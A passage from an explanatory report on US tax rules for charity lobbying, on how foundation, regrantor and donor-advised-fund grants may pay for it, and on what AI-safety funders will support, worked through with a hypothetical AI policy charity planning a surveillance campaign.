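Larkspur could make a similar mistake if all its research counted as grassroots lobbying, which would bring its grassroots total for the year to $370,000. Larkspur would owe $80,000 in tax but keep its exemption, because it had done no grassroots lobbying before. If it spent the planned $90,000 on grassroots lobbying the next year, its four-year total would reach $460,000 and it would lose its exemption for the year after that.

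Newer charities have less protection because they have fewer years to average. In another example in the regulation, a charity loses its exemption after existing for only three years.

A charity that loses its exemption this way must reapply and show that it will not knowingly break the lobbying rules. Kindell and Reilly say that, with some exceptions, it can never become a 501(c)(4) organization. A group that wants to lobby without limit therefore can't simply overspend as a charity and convert afterward.

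### One allowance for every issue

The formula is the same whatever the subject of the lobbying. Larkspur has $80,000 left after its frontier AI lobbying. If it spends more than that on surveillance lobbying, it must cut its frontier AI lobbying by the excess to avoid the tax. Its staff would then have to decide, for example, whether a meeting about warrants was worth more than one about safety testing for new models.

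Raising more money helps only a little, because at Larkspur's size each extra dollar of spending adds five cents to the overall limit and just over a cent to the grassroots limit. To run the project as planned without paying tax, Larkspur would need a grassroots limit of $90,000, which requires a budget of $4.2 million.

A charity's lobbying limit stops rising at $1 million, which it reaches when it spends $17 million a year. The first $1.5 million of spending allows $225,000 of lobbying, and the next $15.5 million, at 5 percent, allows the remaining $775,000. A charity that spends $40 million a year has the same $1 million limit, only 2.5 percent of its budget, and may spend just $250,000 of that on grassroots lobbying. Congress set the cap in 1976 and has never adjusted it for inflation.

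The vague test may therefore allow a large charity to do more lobbying. If 5 percent is safe, the $40 million charity could spend $2 million on lobbying without the election, twice what it could spend with it. The two limits are equal at a budget of $20 million. But without the election, the charity would be relying on an old rule of thumb, under a test that also counts volunteers' time.

Some big spenders on lobbying seem to avoid the election. In *The Retreat of Influence*, a study for Independent Sector, a national association of nonprofits, Faulk, Kim and MacIndoe (2023) compared tax returns from 2016 to 2019. The typical charity that had made the election spent $10,394 a year on lobbying, compared with $4,688 for the typical lobbying charity that had not. Yet the charities without the election spent slightly more in total, $244 million against $227 million, so a few of them must have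 spent very large sums.

A large charity can't get around the cap by splitting itself into several smaller ones under common control. If one charity's governing documents bind it to another's decisions on legislation, or if their boards overlap enough for one to control the other's legislative positions, the IRS treats them as a single organization when applying the limits.

This competition for the allowance gives a frontier-risk organization an ordinary reason to stay out of a surveillance campaign, whatever its funders think. The reason applies only to a charity close to its limit. It is also a much stronger reason not to buy advertisements than not to sign a coalition letter, because signing uses almost none of the allowance.

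### Redesigning the campaign

Larkspur can bring the project within both limits without reducing its total budget. It could move $50,000 from advertisements that ask people to call their senators to work that doesn't count as lobbying:

| | Original plan | Redesigned plan |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying on frontier AI | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Direct lobbying on surveillance | $30,000 | $30,000 |
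| Grassroots lobbying on surveillance | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| All lobbying | $340,000 | $290,000 |
| Surveillance research and public education | $280,000 | $330,000 |
| Tax | $10,000 | $0 |

The new plan leaves $10,000 for overhead or mistakes. Larkspur could spend the $50,000 on a court brief, comments to the Justice Department, or advertisements that explain how AI makes surveillance cheaper. But there would be fewer phone calls to senators, and those calls may be what the campaign most needs.

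Spreading the work over two tax years would avoid that cost. Suppose Larkspur's tax year is the calendar year and it spends half of the $120,000 in December 2026 and half in early 2027. If its other lobbying stayed the same, it would spend $280,000 on lobbying each year, including $45,000 on grassroots lobbying, and would owe nothing. But the second half of the campaign would come too late if Congress put the Section 702 renewal into the December defense bill.

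Larkspur could also use volunteers, because the 501(h) limits apply to spending and don't restrict what unpaid supporters do at their own expense. In one of the regulation's examples, many volunteers do substantial lobbying for a charity and none of it counts toward the limits. Larkspur would still have to count what it spent on organizing them. Manny concludes that an electing charity that favors cheap methods can lobby "almost without limitation", but this applies more to emails and volunteer visits than to the paid advertising in Larkspur's plan.

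Larkspur could also move some of the lobbying to a 501(c)(4) affiliate, but it would have to set one up first.

### How many charities lobby, and how many know they can

Most American charities never need to make these calculations because they don't lobby, and many don't know that the law allows it. The evidence for this comes mainly from two surveys done about twenty years apart.

Researchers from Tufts University and two nonprofit groups ran the earlier study in 2000, and Jeffrey Berry and David Arons drew on it for their book *A Voice for Nonprofits* (2003). The researchers obtained data on 1,738 charities, interviewed the heads of 40 of them and held 17 focus groups. One executive told them, "We're not allowed to lobby." They also gave charity leaders an eight-question quiz on what the law allows. Berry (2020) reports in *Expanding Nonprofit Advocacy* that barely half knew that a charity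 may support or oppose federal legislation.

Charities that had made the 501(h) election did much more advocacy than those that had not. Berry takes this as evidence that clearer rules lead to more lobbying, but charities that already planned to lobby may be the ones that file the form. Berry also reports that the IRS does not audit electing charities more often than others, so fear of an audit is a poor reason not to elect.

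Faulk and colleagues asked many of the same questions in a survey that ran from June 2022 to January 2023. They drew a random sample of charities with at least $50,000 in yearly revenue, excluding hospitals and universities, and 2,282 completed the survey. In the previous five years, 31 percent had done some advocacy or lobbying, and about 13 percent had lobbied. Larger charities were more likely to have done either. Among those spending under $100,000 a year, 17 percent had, compared with 48 percent of those spending between $1 million and $10 million, the group Larkspur would belong to.

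Only 32 percent of charities knew they could support or oppose federal legislation. Even among those with budgets of $10 million or more, only half knew they could lobby for or against a bill.

The most quoted result is that the share of charities that had ever lobbied fell from 74 percent in 2000 to 25 percent in 2022. Much of that drop may come from the 2000 sample, which deliberately included extra charities that lobbied or had made the election. Such charities were about 2.5 percent of the total but supplied 1,155 of the 1,738 responses.

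A fairer comparison, limited to charities that neither reported lobbying expenses nor made the election, still shows a decline. Their average level of lobbying fell from 0.9 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (ongoing). The share that knew they could take a side on federal legislation fell from 54 to 32 percent.

Tax returns show the opposite trend. Faulk and colleagues counted 8,571 charities reporting lobbying expenses around 2003 and 10,233 in the later returns, and their total lobbying spending rose by about two-thirds after inflation. Both trends could be real if a small group of charities is lobbying more while the rest lose interest.

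The wording of the questions may matter too, because some leaders may now avoid calling their work advocacy even when they do it. MacIndoe, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Pursuit of Influence*, interviewed 40 of the 2022 survey's respondents. Kim attributes the decline to charities' fear of seeming to take sides, according to the Schar School of Policy and Government's *New Report Reveals More Measured Approach to Political Advocacy Among Nonprofits* (2024).

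In the 2022 survey, 44 percent of charities active on policy said tax law or IRS rules mostly discouraged them from trying to influence policy, while 18 percent said the same of donors' preferences. Nearly a third said donors encouraged them. On average, these charities seem to see the law as a bigger obstacle than their donors.

The survey provides little evidence about AI groups. It had no category for them, and its sample came from 2018 tax files, which left out every charity founded later. Only 7.8 percent of the charities the researchers approached took part. A few dozen of the roughly 290,000 eligible charities were frontier-risk organizations, so the survey probably reached none of them.

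The survey's result on donors may not apply to AI safety groups. The policy-active charities in the survey received about 17 percent of their revenue from foundations and companies, while many AI safety groups depend on a few large funders for most of their money. Ignorance of the law is also unlikely to explain the caution of a group such as the Center for AI Safety, which has its own lobbying affiliate, though it might explain the caution of a small research charity that has never hired a lobbyist.

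Each charity's own tax return is better evidence. A charity that lobbies reports on Schedule C of Form 990 whether it has made the 501(h) election and how much it spent on lobbying, so anyone can calculate how much of its allowance it left unused. Returns covering 2026 will not appear before 2027.

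## Checking which grants can pay for the work

The 501(h) limits apply to what Larkspur spends on lobbying, whoever gave it the money. Separate rules govern what each funder may pay for. Larkspur could have $80,000 of its allowance left but be unable to use it because every grant it holds prohibits lobbying. Even if it found funders who may lawfully pay for its whole surveillance project, it could still owe tax for exceeding its own limit.

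Much depends on whether the funder has earmarked the money for lobbying. In a letter answering a charity's questions, the IRS (2004) defined earmarking a grant for lobbying as making it with an oral or written agreement that the grantee will use it to lobby. Knowing that the grantee lobbies is not enough. If a foundation reads in Larkspur's proposal that staff will visit Senate offices and then sends an unrestricted grant, it has not earmarked the money. But if a foundation officer says on the phone that the money is for those visits and Larkspur's director agrees, the foundation has earmarked the grant, regardless of the grant letter's wording.

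| Source of money | May it support a charity that lobbies? | May it earmark money for lobbying? | If the recipient is a 501(c)(4) organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, general support grant | Yes | No | Charitable work only, with a written lobbying ban |
| Private foundation, project grant | Yes, up to the project's non-lobbying budget | No | Charitable work only, with a written lobbying ban |
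| Public charity that regrants | Yes | Yes, within its own lobbying limit | Allowed, but the recipient's lobbying may use up the regrantor's limit |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes | Risky, because proposed rules would tax it | Charitable work only, with close oversight |
| 501(c)(4) funder | Yes | Yes | May pay for lobbying |
| Individual | Yes | Yes | May pay for lobbying, without a deduction |

### General support from a private foundation

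A private foundation that pays for lobbying owes a tax of 20 percent of the amount. According to the Internal Revenue Code's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*, a manager who knowingly agreed to the payment can owe 5 percent, and the foundation owes another 100 percent if it doesn't correct the payment in time. A foundation that earmarked $120,000 for Larkspur's surveillance lobbying would therefore owe $24,000, and another $120,000 if it missed the deadline for correcting the payment.

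A general support grant avoids this tax as long as the foundation doesn't earmark it for lobbying. Larkspur may then spend the money on any of its work, including advertisements asking people to call their senators. Alliance for Justice's *Grants & Lobbying* points out that a charity can also tell the foundation afterward that it spent the grant on lobbying. These rules apply whether or not the charity has made the 501(h) election.

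The foundation is safe even if the charity later lobbies far too much. In one example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a foundation makes a general support grant to a charity that it knows went over its lobbying limits in some earlier years, though never by enough to threaten its exemption. The charity then spends so much on lobbying that it loses its exemption, but the foundation owes nothing because neither it nor its insiders controlled the charity's lobbying.

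General support has to go to the organization as a whole. A foundation that wants to pay for Larkspur's surveillance work but not its frontier AI work has to make a project grant, which requires a calculation.

### The project-grant calculation

The IRS's *Specific project grants* gives two conditions. The foundation must not earmark any of the grant for lobbying, and its total grants to the project for that year must not exceed the charity's budget for the project's non-lobbying activities. Larkspur's $400,000 project includes $120,000 of lobbying, so one foundation may give it up to $280,000.

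| Grants to the project in one year | Amount taxed | Foundation's 20% tax |
|---|---|---|
| $280,000 from one foundation | $0 | $0 |
| $300,000 from one foundation | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| $400,000 from one foundation | $120,000 | $24,000 |
| Two grants of $200,000 from the same foundation | $120,000 | $24,000 |
| $200,000 from each of two foundations | $0 | $0 |
| $280,000 from one foundation, with $30,000 earmarked for Senate meetings | $30,000 | $6,000 |

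If two foundations give $200,000 each, their grants pay for the entire project, including the lobbying, and nobody owes the foundation tax, because the regulation adds together only grants "by the same private foundation". The IRS letter confirms that a foundation doesn't have to consider the project's other funders. Alliance for Justice gives a similar example, in which two foundations each give $50,000 to a $100,000 project that includes $30,000 of lobbying. Neither owes tax, because neither has given more than the $70,000 budgeted for other work.

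Each of Larkspur's two foundations could likewise assume that its $200,000 went toward the $280,000 of research and education. These assumptions can't both be true, since the grants total $400,000, but the rule doesn't require them to be. Larkspur would still owe the $5,000 tax for exceeding its own lobbying limit.

*The Project Grant Rule*, Alliance for Justice's guide for funders, says that a foundation cannot be a project's only funder. The regulation has no such condition, but its limit on the size of a grant has much the same effect when a project includes lobbying. If one foundation gives the full $280,000, the other $120,000 has to come from somewhere else, such as individual donors or fees. Larkspur doesn't have to raise that money before applying, but a foundation that knew no other money was coming would have good reason to doubt Larkspur's budget.

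The budget matters because the foundation's tax depends on what the charity planned to spend on lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation funds a university's pesticide research after seeing a budget with no lobbying in it. The university spends some of the money sending a representative to testify in Congress on a pesticide bill, and the foundation still owes no tax. Larkspur could also spend part of a project grant on the project's lobbying, unless the grant agreement forbade it.

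A foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. The law requires only a total for lobbying and a total for everything else. Larkspur should use the tax definition of lobbying for these totals, since the figures it would report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act could be quite different. Some foundations may also want a margin for error. Alliance for Justice suggests that a cautious foundation might give at most 85 percent of the non-lobbying budget, which for Larkspur would be $238,000.

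A charity that underestimates its lobbying can lose later payments. In another example, a foundation promises a charity $40,000 a year for three years toward a project costing $100,000 a year. The charity budgets $50,000 a year for lobbying but spends $90,000 in the first year. The foundation owes no tax on its first payment, because it had no reason to doubt the budget when it paid. If it makes the second payment after learning of the overspending, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of that payment is taxable. A sensible foundation would stop paying, as the foundation does in the regulation's first version of this example.

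For a grant lasting more than one year, the foundation can count either what it pays each year or an equal share of the total for each year, as long as it uses the same method throughout. Suppose Larkspur spread its project evenly over 2027 and 2028. Each year's budget would be $200,000, including $60,000 for lobbying, so one foundation could give $140,000 a year. If the foundation paid all $280,000 at the start and counted by payment, it would exceed the first year's limit by $140,000. If it counted equal shares, it would stay within the limit both years and owe nothing.

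None of this applies to advocacy that isn't lobbying. A foundation may earmark money for a brief in the *Hasbajrami* appeal, a balanced report on AI and Section 702, or comments to the Justice Department on its search rules. Under Larkspur's redesigned plan, which moves $50,000 from advertisements to such work, one foundation could give the project $330,000 instead of $280,000.

### Regrantors and donor-advised funds

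Some grantmakers, such as community foundations, are public charities that collect money from many donors and pass it on. Because they may lobby, they may also earmark a grant for another group's lobbying. The money then counts against the grantmaker's lobbying limit when it makes the grant and against the recipient's when the recipient spends it.

A regrantor that has made the 501(h) election has to keep records of how such grants are spent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), money earmarked for direct lobbying counts as grassroots lobbying unless the regrantor can show that the recipient spent it on direct lobbying. If the regrantor gave Larkspur $30,000 for Senate meetings and kept no proof of how Larkspur used the money, the full $30,000 would count against the regrantor's much smaller grassroots allowance. For grants that it doesn't earmark, the regrantor can generally follow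 the same general support and project rules as a private foundation, and the grants don't count against its limit.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity (the sponsor). The donor usually takes a tax deduction when putting money in and recommends grants later, but the sponsor legally controls the money. Grants from these funds to public charities are generally not taxable, so a donor-advised fund can give Larkspur general support.

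In November 2023, the Treasury and the IRS proposed regulations that could change this. United Philanthropy Forum, a national network of philanthropy associations, objected in *Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, REG–142338–07* (2024) that the proposal would tax distributions used for lobbying, even lobbying that the recipient charity may lawfully do. Sponsors and recipients might have to trace how each grant was spent. The Forum asked the government to drop the rule or limit it to lobbying that the funds pay for directly.

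The government had not finalized the regulations by May 8, 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*. If it adopts them as proposed, the sponsor would owe 20 percent of a taxable distribution, and managers who knowingly agreed to it would owe 5 percent.

Sponsors can also impose their own restrictions. Fidelity's charitable arm says its grants "cannot be used for lobbying", according to the Washington Examiner's *Major charity raises legal questions by funding pro-Harris dark money operation*. A donor who wants to pay for Larkspur's lobbying should ask the sponsor before recommending a grant, or give from a bank account instead. Donors can't take back money they have put into a donor-advised fund, so Quirk's *When is a dollar not a dollar?* warns people with political goals that putting all their money into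 one "could be a huge mistake".

### Funders that may pay for lobbying directly

A 501(c)(4) organization can pay others to lobby, as long as the lobbying furthers its own exempt purposes. It could give Larkspur $30,000 expressly for meetings about the Government Surveillance Reform Act without owing the tax that a private foundation would owe on the same grant. Larkspur would still have to count the $30,000 against its lobbying limit.

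Individuals can do the same with their own money. A donor could write "for your advertisements on the surveillance bill" on a check to Larkspur, but should check whether the gift is still deductible. Individual donors are especially useful to a charity whose foundation grants all forbid lobbying. They may be even more useful to 501(c)(4) organizations, which have fewer ways to raise money for lobbying. An October 2025 discussion, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the groups looking for money.

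### Grants to a 501(c)(4) organization

A private foundation may give to a 501(c)(4) organization, but only for charitable work, and none of the money may pay for lobbying. A foundation could make a $280,000 project grant to Larkspur, and Larkspur could spend some of it on Senate meetings. But if the foundation gave the same amount to a 501(c)(4) organization, none of it could pay for Senate meetings, even though such organizations exist partly because they may lobby freely.

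The foundation must also exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means checking that the grantee spends the money as agreed. Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024) describes the steps. The foundation first looks into the grantee's managers and its record with earlier grants. Both sides then sign an agreement that states the purpose of the grant and forbids lobbying with it. The grantee must report every year, keep records, let the foundation see its books and repay anything it spends on other purposes. The foundation reports the grant to the IRS. If it follows these steps, it owes no tax even if the grantee misuses the money. It doesn't have to verify the grantee's reports unless it has reason to doubt them.

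A foundation grant can still help a 501(c)(4) organization that lobbies. If the foundation pays for the organization's research on surveillance, the organization can lobby with the membership dues or individual gifts it would have spent on that research.

Donor-advised funds face similar rules. The Internal Revenue Code taxes a payment from such a fund to an organization that isn't a public charity unless the payment has a charitable purpose and the fund's sponsor exercises expenditure responsibility. The Washington Examiner questioned a payment by Fidelity's fund to a 501(c)(4) organization because gifts to such organizations typically aren't deductible, and the fund's donors had generally already taken a deduction. The payment could have been lawful, depending on its purpose and how closely Fidelity supervised it.

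A public charity that regrants has more freedom here, but it can accidentally use up its lobbying allowance. If it gives unrestricted money to a 501(c)(4) organization, the recipient's lobbying counts as the regrantor's own, up to the size of the grant, even if the recipient paid for it with other money. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Lobbying & Grants to Non-501(c)(3) Entities* gives the example of a $50,000 grant to an organization that spends $20,000 on grassroots lobbying and $5,000 on direct lobbying. The regrantor must count all $25,000. If the organization had spent $55,000 on grassroots lobbying, the regrantor would count the full $50,000 against its grassroots limit.

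The regrantor can avoid this by making a "controlled grant". It must limit the grant to a specific project that serves its own non-lobbying purposes and keep records of how the recipient used the money. This protects the regrantor's allowance, but the recipient can no longer use the money for lobbying.

### What the grant agreement adds

A private foundation doesn't have to forbid lobbying when it gives to a public charity, as the IRS confirmed in its 2004 letter. Many foundations forbid it anyway in their grant agreements, and Larkspur is contractually bound by any such agreement it signs.

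Foundations understandably fear the tax on lobbying, and a ban on using their money for lobbying is easier to explain to a board than the project-grant calculation. But a ban adds little protection for a foundation that follows the rules. The regulation gives two examples of a grant to a $200,000 project that budgets $20,000 for lobbying. In one, the foundation gives $150,000 with no ban. In the other, it gives $180,000 and obtains an enforceable promise that none of the money will go to lobbying. It owes no tax in either case. It would also owe none on $180,000 without the promise, because the project's non-lobbying budget is $180,000.

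*Grant Agreements and Lobbying* (Grantmakers In Health, 2011) urges foundations to replace the ban with a clause that forbids only lobbying that the tax code doesn't permit. It was written by the legal director for advocacy at Alliance for Justice. That group campaigns for more nonprofit advocacy, so it has an interest in this advice, but the IRS letter supports the advice on the law. Alliance for Justice says that "many funders" use the bans for project grants but gives no figures, so it is harder to establish how common they are.

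AI safety regrantors have used restrictive terms too. In 2023 an advocate for pausing AI development applied for money from Manifund, a charity that regrants to AI safety projects. Its standard contract required the recipient to carry out 501(c)(3) activities. After the applicant asked for a change, Manifund eventually drew up a different contract that allowed the advocacy, provided such work did not become a substantial part of what Manifund funded. The original restriction was therefore a choice of contract terms.

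A clause that limits a grant to "charitable purposes" may or may not allow lobbying, because people use the phrase in two ways. A charity may lawfully do some lobbying, so Larkspur might read the clause as allowing it. But Alliance for Justice leaves lobbying out of "charitable purposes" when it explains foundation grants to 501(c)(4) organizations, and the proposed rules for donor-advised funds also leave it out. Larkspur should ask the funder to confirm in writing whether the agreement permits lobbying, and avoid any wording that could turn the reply into an agreement that Larkspur will lobby.

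Before committing money to the surveillance project, the director should check at least five clauses in each agreement:

| Clause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the grant covers all of Larkspur's work, or only "frontier AI" or another named project that may exclude surveillance |
| Lobbying ban | Whether it covers only the grant money or everything Larkspur does, and whether it also bans advocacy that isn't lobbying |
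| Budget changes | How much money Larkspur may move between activities before it needs the funder's approval |
| Publicity | Whether the funder must approve only statements that mention it, or any publication the grant pays for |
| Renewal | Whether later payments depend on agreed results, on a new application or on the funder's discretion |

The purpose clause can rule out the project even where the lobbying clause would allow it. A grant for research on dangerous AI capabilities can't pay for a campaign on search warrants just because both involve AI. The budget clause matters if Larkspur wants to act quickly on the December defense bill, because the money could be useless if the funder takes a month to approve a change. Foundations can keep some control over changes without making a grant taxable. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation does this by reserving the right to renegotiate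 if the charity departs substantially from the grant's terms.

If a ban covers only the grant money, Larkspur can still lobby with other funds, so the director also needs to add up how much of the budget is free of such bans. The redesigned plan requires $290,000 for lobbying, including the work on frontier AI, and the salaries and overhead behind that lobbying must also come from unrestricted money. If lobbying bans cover more than $2,710,000 of Larkspur's $3 million budget, it can't carry out the plan, even though the plan is within its 501(h) limits.

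## Finding out what catastrophic-risk funders will support

Larkspur's grant agreements determine how it can spend the money it already has. To raise new money for the surveillance project, the director has to find a funder that considers surveillance part of its mission, and there are few funders to ask.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on November 1, 2026, profiles thirteen funders. Manifund expects them to give roughly $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, including about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. That is about 54 percent of the total, down from about 72 percent in 2025. Many of the estimates are guesses from public information, and the total counts some money twice because a few of the funders give through others.

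The field has diversified less than this drop suggests. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total, but AI safety groups can't apply to it. Coefficient Giving mainly directs Moskovitz's giving, but in 2026 he also joined Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. If Larkspur applied to SFF after Coefficient Giving turned it down, it would partly be asking Moskovitz for money again, although different people would evaluate the application.

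Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The largest grant it describes is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. Larkspur can infer little from these totals about the money available for a policy campaign, let alone one about search warrants.

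Losing a large general support grant might endanger Larkspur, though a refusal to fund one $400,000 project would not. If Coefficient Giving supplied half of Larkspur's $3 million budget and then stopped, Larkspur would lose $1.5 million. That is more than the entire seed grant of about $1 million with which EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, started its Transformative AI Fund in August 2026.

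### Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a public call for AI governance work, describes what the funder wanted from policy groups. Coefficient Giving closed the call on January 25, 2026, a month before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, so it did not write the criteria with that year's surveillance fights in mind.

None of the call's six subject areas mentions surveillance, but surveillance work could fit under most of them. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

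| Subject area | What Coefficient Giving wanted | Surveillance work that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Model evaluations, security standards, privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms | Testing how well models can profile people from purchased records |
| Policy development | Government policies worked out in enough detail to debate and implement | Limits on how agencies use the most capable models on Americans' data |
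| Frontier company policy | Practices that AI companies could adopt, such as red lines and outside audits | Ways for a company to check that a government customer obeys a ban on mass surveillance |
| International AI governance | Cooperation between the main states | Little that bears on American search warrants |
| Law | Liability, antitrust, legal tools and careful drafting | Analysis of whether current law allows agencies to run models on Section 702 data |
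| Strategic analysis and threat modeling | Threat models and forecasts of AI progress | A study of how a leader could use AI surveillance to seize power |

Coefficient Giving excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", even if the work fit one of the funder's six subject areas. It would consider exceptional proposals outside those areas, but they also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk. Its two examples of catastrophe were people deliberately misusing advanced AI and people losing control of it.

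Coefficient Giving's call for proposals restricted the subject much more than the opinions applicants could hold about it. The funder expected many strong applicants to hold views that differed significantly from those of most of its AI staff, and it invited proposals from across the political spectrum.

Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for general support than for project grants, because unrestricted grants are broader and harder to assess. It also expected an organization's future plans to "closely align with its own previous successful work". Applicants planning something very different were supposed to ask for a project grant instead. A charity that had succeeded at frontier AI policy therefore had a reason to say it planned more of the same work, even when applying for unrestricted money.

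The call generally discouraged proposals for new organizations with "broad or multifaceted objectives". Coefficient Giving thought a new group should become good at one thing before adding others. This is sensible advice, but it would put a new group at a disadvantage if it wanted to work on both loss of control and civil liberties.

Coefficient Giving's first grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. It would consider a renewal, possibly a larger one, once it had more evidence of success.

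### Three surveillance proposals

If Larkspur had proposed a campaign to stop agencies from buying Americans' records from data brokers, the proposal would probably have failed at the first stage, when staff looked mainly at an applicant's strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, its track record and its judgment. Larkspur has never worked on surveillance. It could show that these purchases harm privacy now, but that would not show that ending them reduces the risk of a global catastrophe.

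Larkspur could instead argue that a future government with much more powerful AI could use purchased records to find and suppress its opponents. It would then have to explain why such a government would obey a law against buying the records. Two decent answers are that a ban could keep agencies from building a system for doing this, and that it could give officials a legal reason to refuse an order. But those answers make the proposal an argument about dictatorship, while the campaign's work would still be about data brokers.

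A research project on AI surveillance as a means of seizing power would have had a much better chance. Anyone trying to seize power has usually needed many people to cooperate, including those who watch potential opponents. If AI can do the watching, fewer people can refuse to help. Coefficient Giving asked for threat models of this kind, and Larkspur's $280,000 research budget falls within the usual range for a first grant. Larkspur would still have needed a clearly limited question, a specific audience and preferably a researcher with a good record.

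The research could end up recommending warrants, but it would mainly be about what a future leader might do with more capable systems. It might include very little about what the FBI does with Section 702 data today. In this way, funding criteria can shift a group's surveillance work from the present to the future, even if no one forbids the group to discuss the present.

Larkspur could have used general support to pay for an article on Section 702 without submitting an application. The article would have taken a few days of staff time, a tiny share of a $3 million budget. The full surveillance project, at $400,000 or 13 percent of the budget, is large enough that Larkspur would probably have to explain it when applying for renewal. A group with general support can't plausibly blame its grant terms for never having published one article.

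### Which Coefficient Giving entity would pay

Staff at Coefficient Giving LLC investigate and recommend grants, but the company doesn't make any itself. Several legally separate entities award the grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the Good Ventures Foundation, Coefficient Giving Advisors (a public charity), donor-advised funds, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund (a 501(c)(4) organization).

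Unlike Good Ventures, the Action Fund may earmark money for lobbying, so tax law alone doesn't prevent Coefficient Giving from arranging funding for a surveillance campaign. If it chose not to, the reason would more likely be its priorities, its donors' preferences or a shortage of money in an entity that can fund lobbying.

The entities are separate, but control of them overlaps. Tuna chairs the LLC's board, and Moskovitz sits on it with Alexander Berger and Elie Hassenfeld. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* calls Good Ventures its most significant partner, for which it acts as "outsourced foundation staff". But applicants to the AI governance call could let Coefficient Giving share their proposals with more than 20 other donors, so a proposal that Good Ventures didn't want could still be funded by one of them.

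### The argument over what Good Ventures declines

In 2024, Luke Muehlhauser and Oliver Habryka argued about, among other things, how often other donors step in. Muehlhauser leads the AI governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving, which was then called Open Philanthropy. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong.

Good Ventures had decided that year to leave a handful of small areas, worth less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and by default not to enter new ones soon. One field it declined to enter was research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. In online discussions with critics, Moskovitz objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations, because controversial grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence. He also found that people held him responsible for whatever his grantees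 later did. He said many people in San Francisco associated him with a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported the district attorney.

Habryka made the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work that was even slightly right of center, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and didn't want to be associated with it. He argued that groups that depended on this money would therefore avoid working with conservatives, and that AI policy would become more partisan.

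Muehlhauser thought most such guesses were wrong. Posting as lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy declined most of the opportunities it saw, for many reasons, often because another donor suited them better. In the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Grantees often disagreed with Open Philanthropy and with each other, and several regularly criticized leading AI companies. He also said that his team had looked for right-of-center policy projects for years and was limited by a shortage of good projects rather than of money.

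When another participant pressed Muehlhauser about Good Ventures itself, he acknowledged that the foundation had said it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed.

Habryka replied that the other donors mattered much less than Muehlhauser implied. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and he pointed out that the other donors rejected most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. He also thought Open Philanthropy's staff had to stay aligned with Good Ventures and would therefore misjudge projects that might embarrass it. Muehlhauser rejected the 95 percent figure, particularly for his own team, and Habryka conceded that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance.

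Much of Habryka's evidence came from private conversations that outsiders can't check. His nonprofit had lost Open Philanthropy funding for some of its programs, which gave him both direct experience of the change and a reason to resent it. Muehlhauser was defending his own employer's grantmaking, so his admission about Good Ventures is stronger evidence than his general assurances. The admission shows that a major donor had a political limit that applicants could not have learned from the published criteria, but not that the limit was as broad as Habryka said.

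There is less evidence on how grantees reacted. Habryka told Moskovitz that people in the field had become more cautious. Moskovitz accepted that Habryka understood their feelings better than he did, and agreed that his decisions had caused a "chilling effect", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. The concession is notable because it came from the donor, but he based it on Habryka's account rather than on anything grantees had told him.

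Good Ventures relaxed its position in October 2025. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case, as well as work on digital minds. He did not consider this a huge change, since Coefficient Giving was increasingly working with other donors.

The dispute was about right-of-center advocacy, not surveillance. The Government Surveillance Reform Act has supporters in both parties, so a donor who avoided conservative advocacy would have no obvious reason to avoid the bill. Larkspur's director can still learn from the episode that a funder may have limits it reveals only when asked. The director could ask the person who handles Larkspur's grant whether a surveillance campaign would be a problem, and keep a written record of the answer.

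### Funders with a wider scope

SFF comes closest to inviting Larkspur's project. Alongside its main track, it runs a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with its own evaluators. The Freedom Track aims to protect individual liberties, including privacy, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The Fairness Track covers monopolistic control of advanced AI and abuses of power based on unfair discrimination.

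The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains the fund's interest in freedom by describing AI as "a force-multiplier for those who wish to control others". The fund values freedom and fairness in themselves and as ways to reduce later risks. Larkspur could therefore defend warrants to the fund as a protection for privacy, without proving that they would help prevent a catastrophe.

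Each SFF evaluator estimates how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and the donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money. In 2025 the donor could also adjust the final amounts. One enthusiastic evaluator can get a project funded, which helps unusual proposals.

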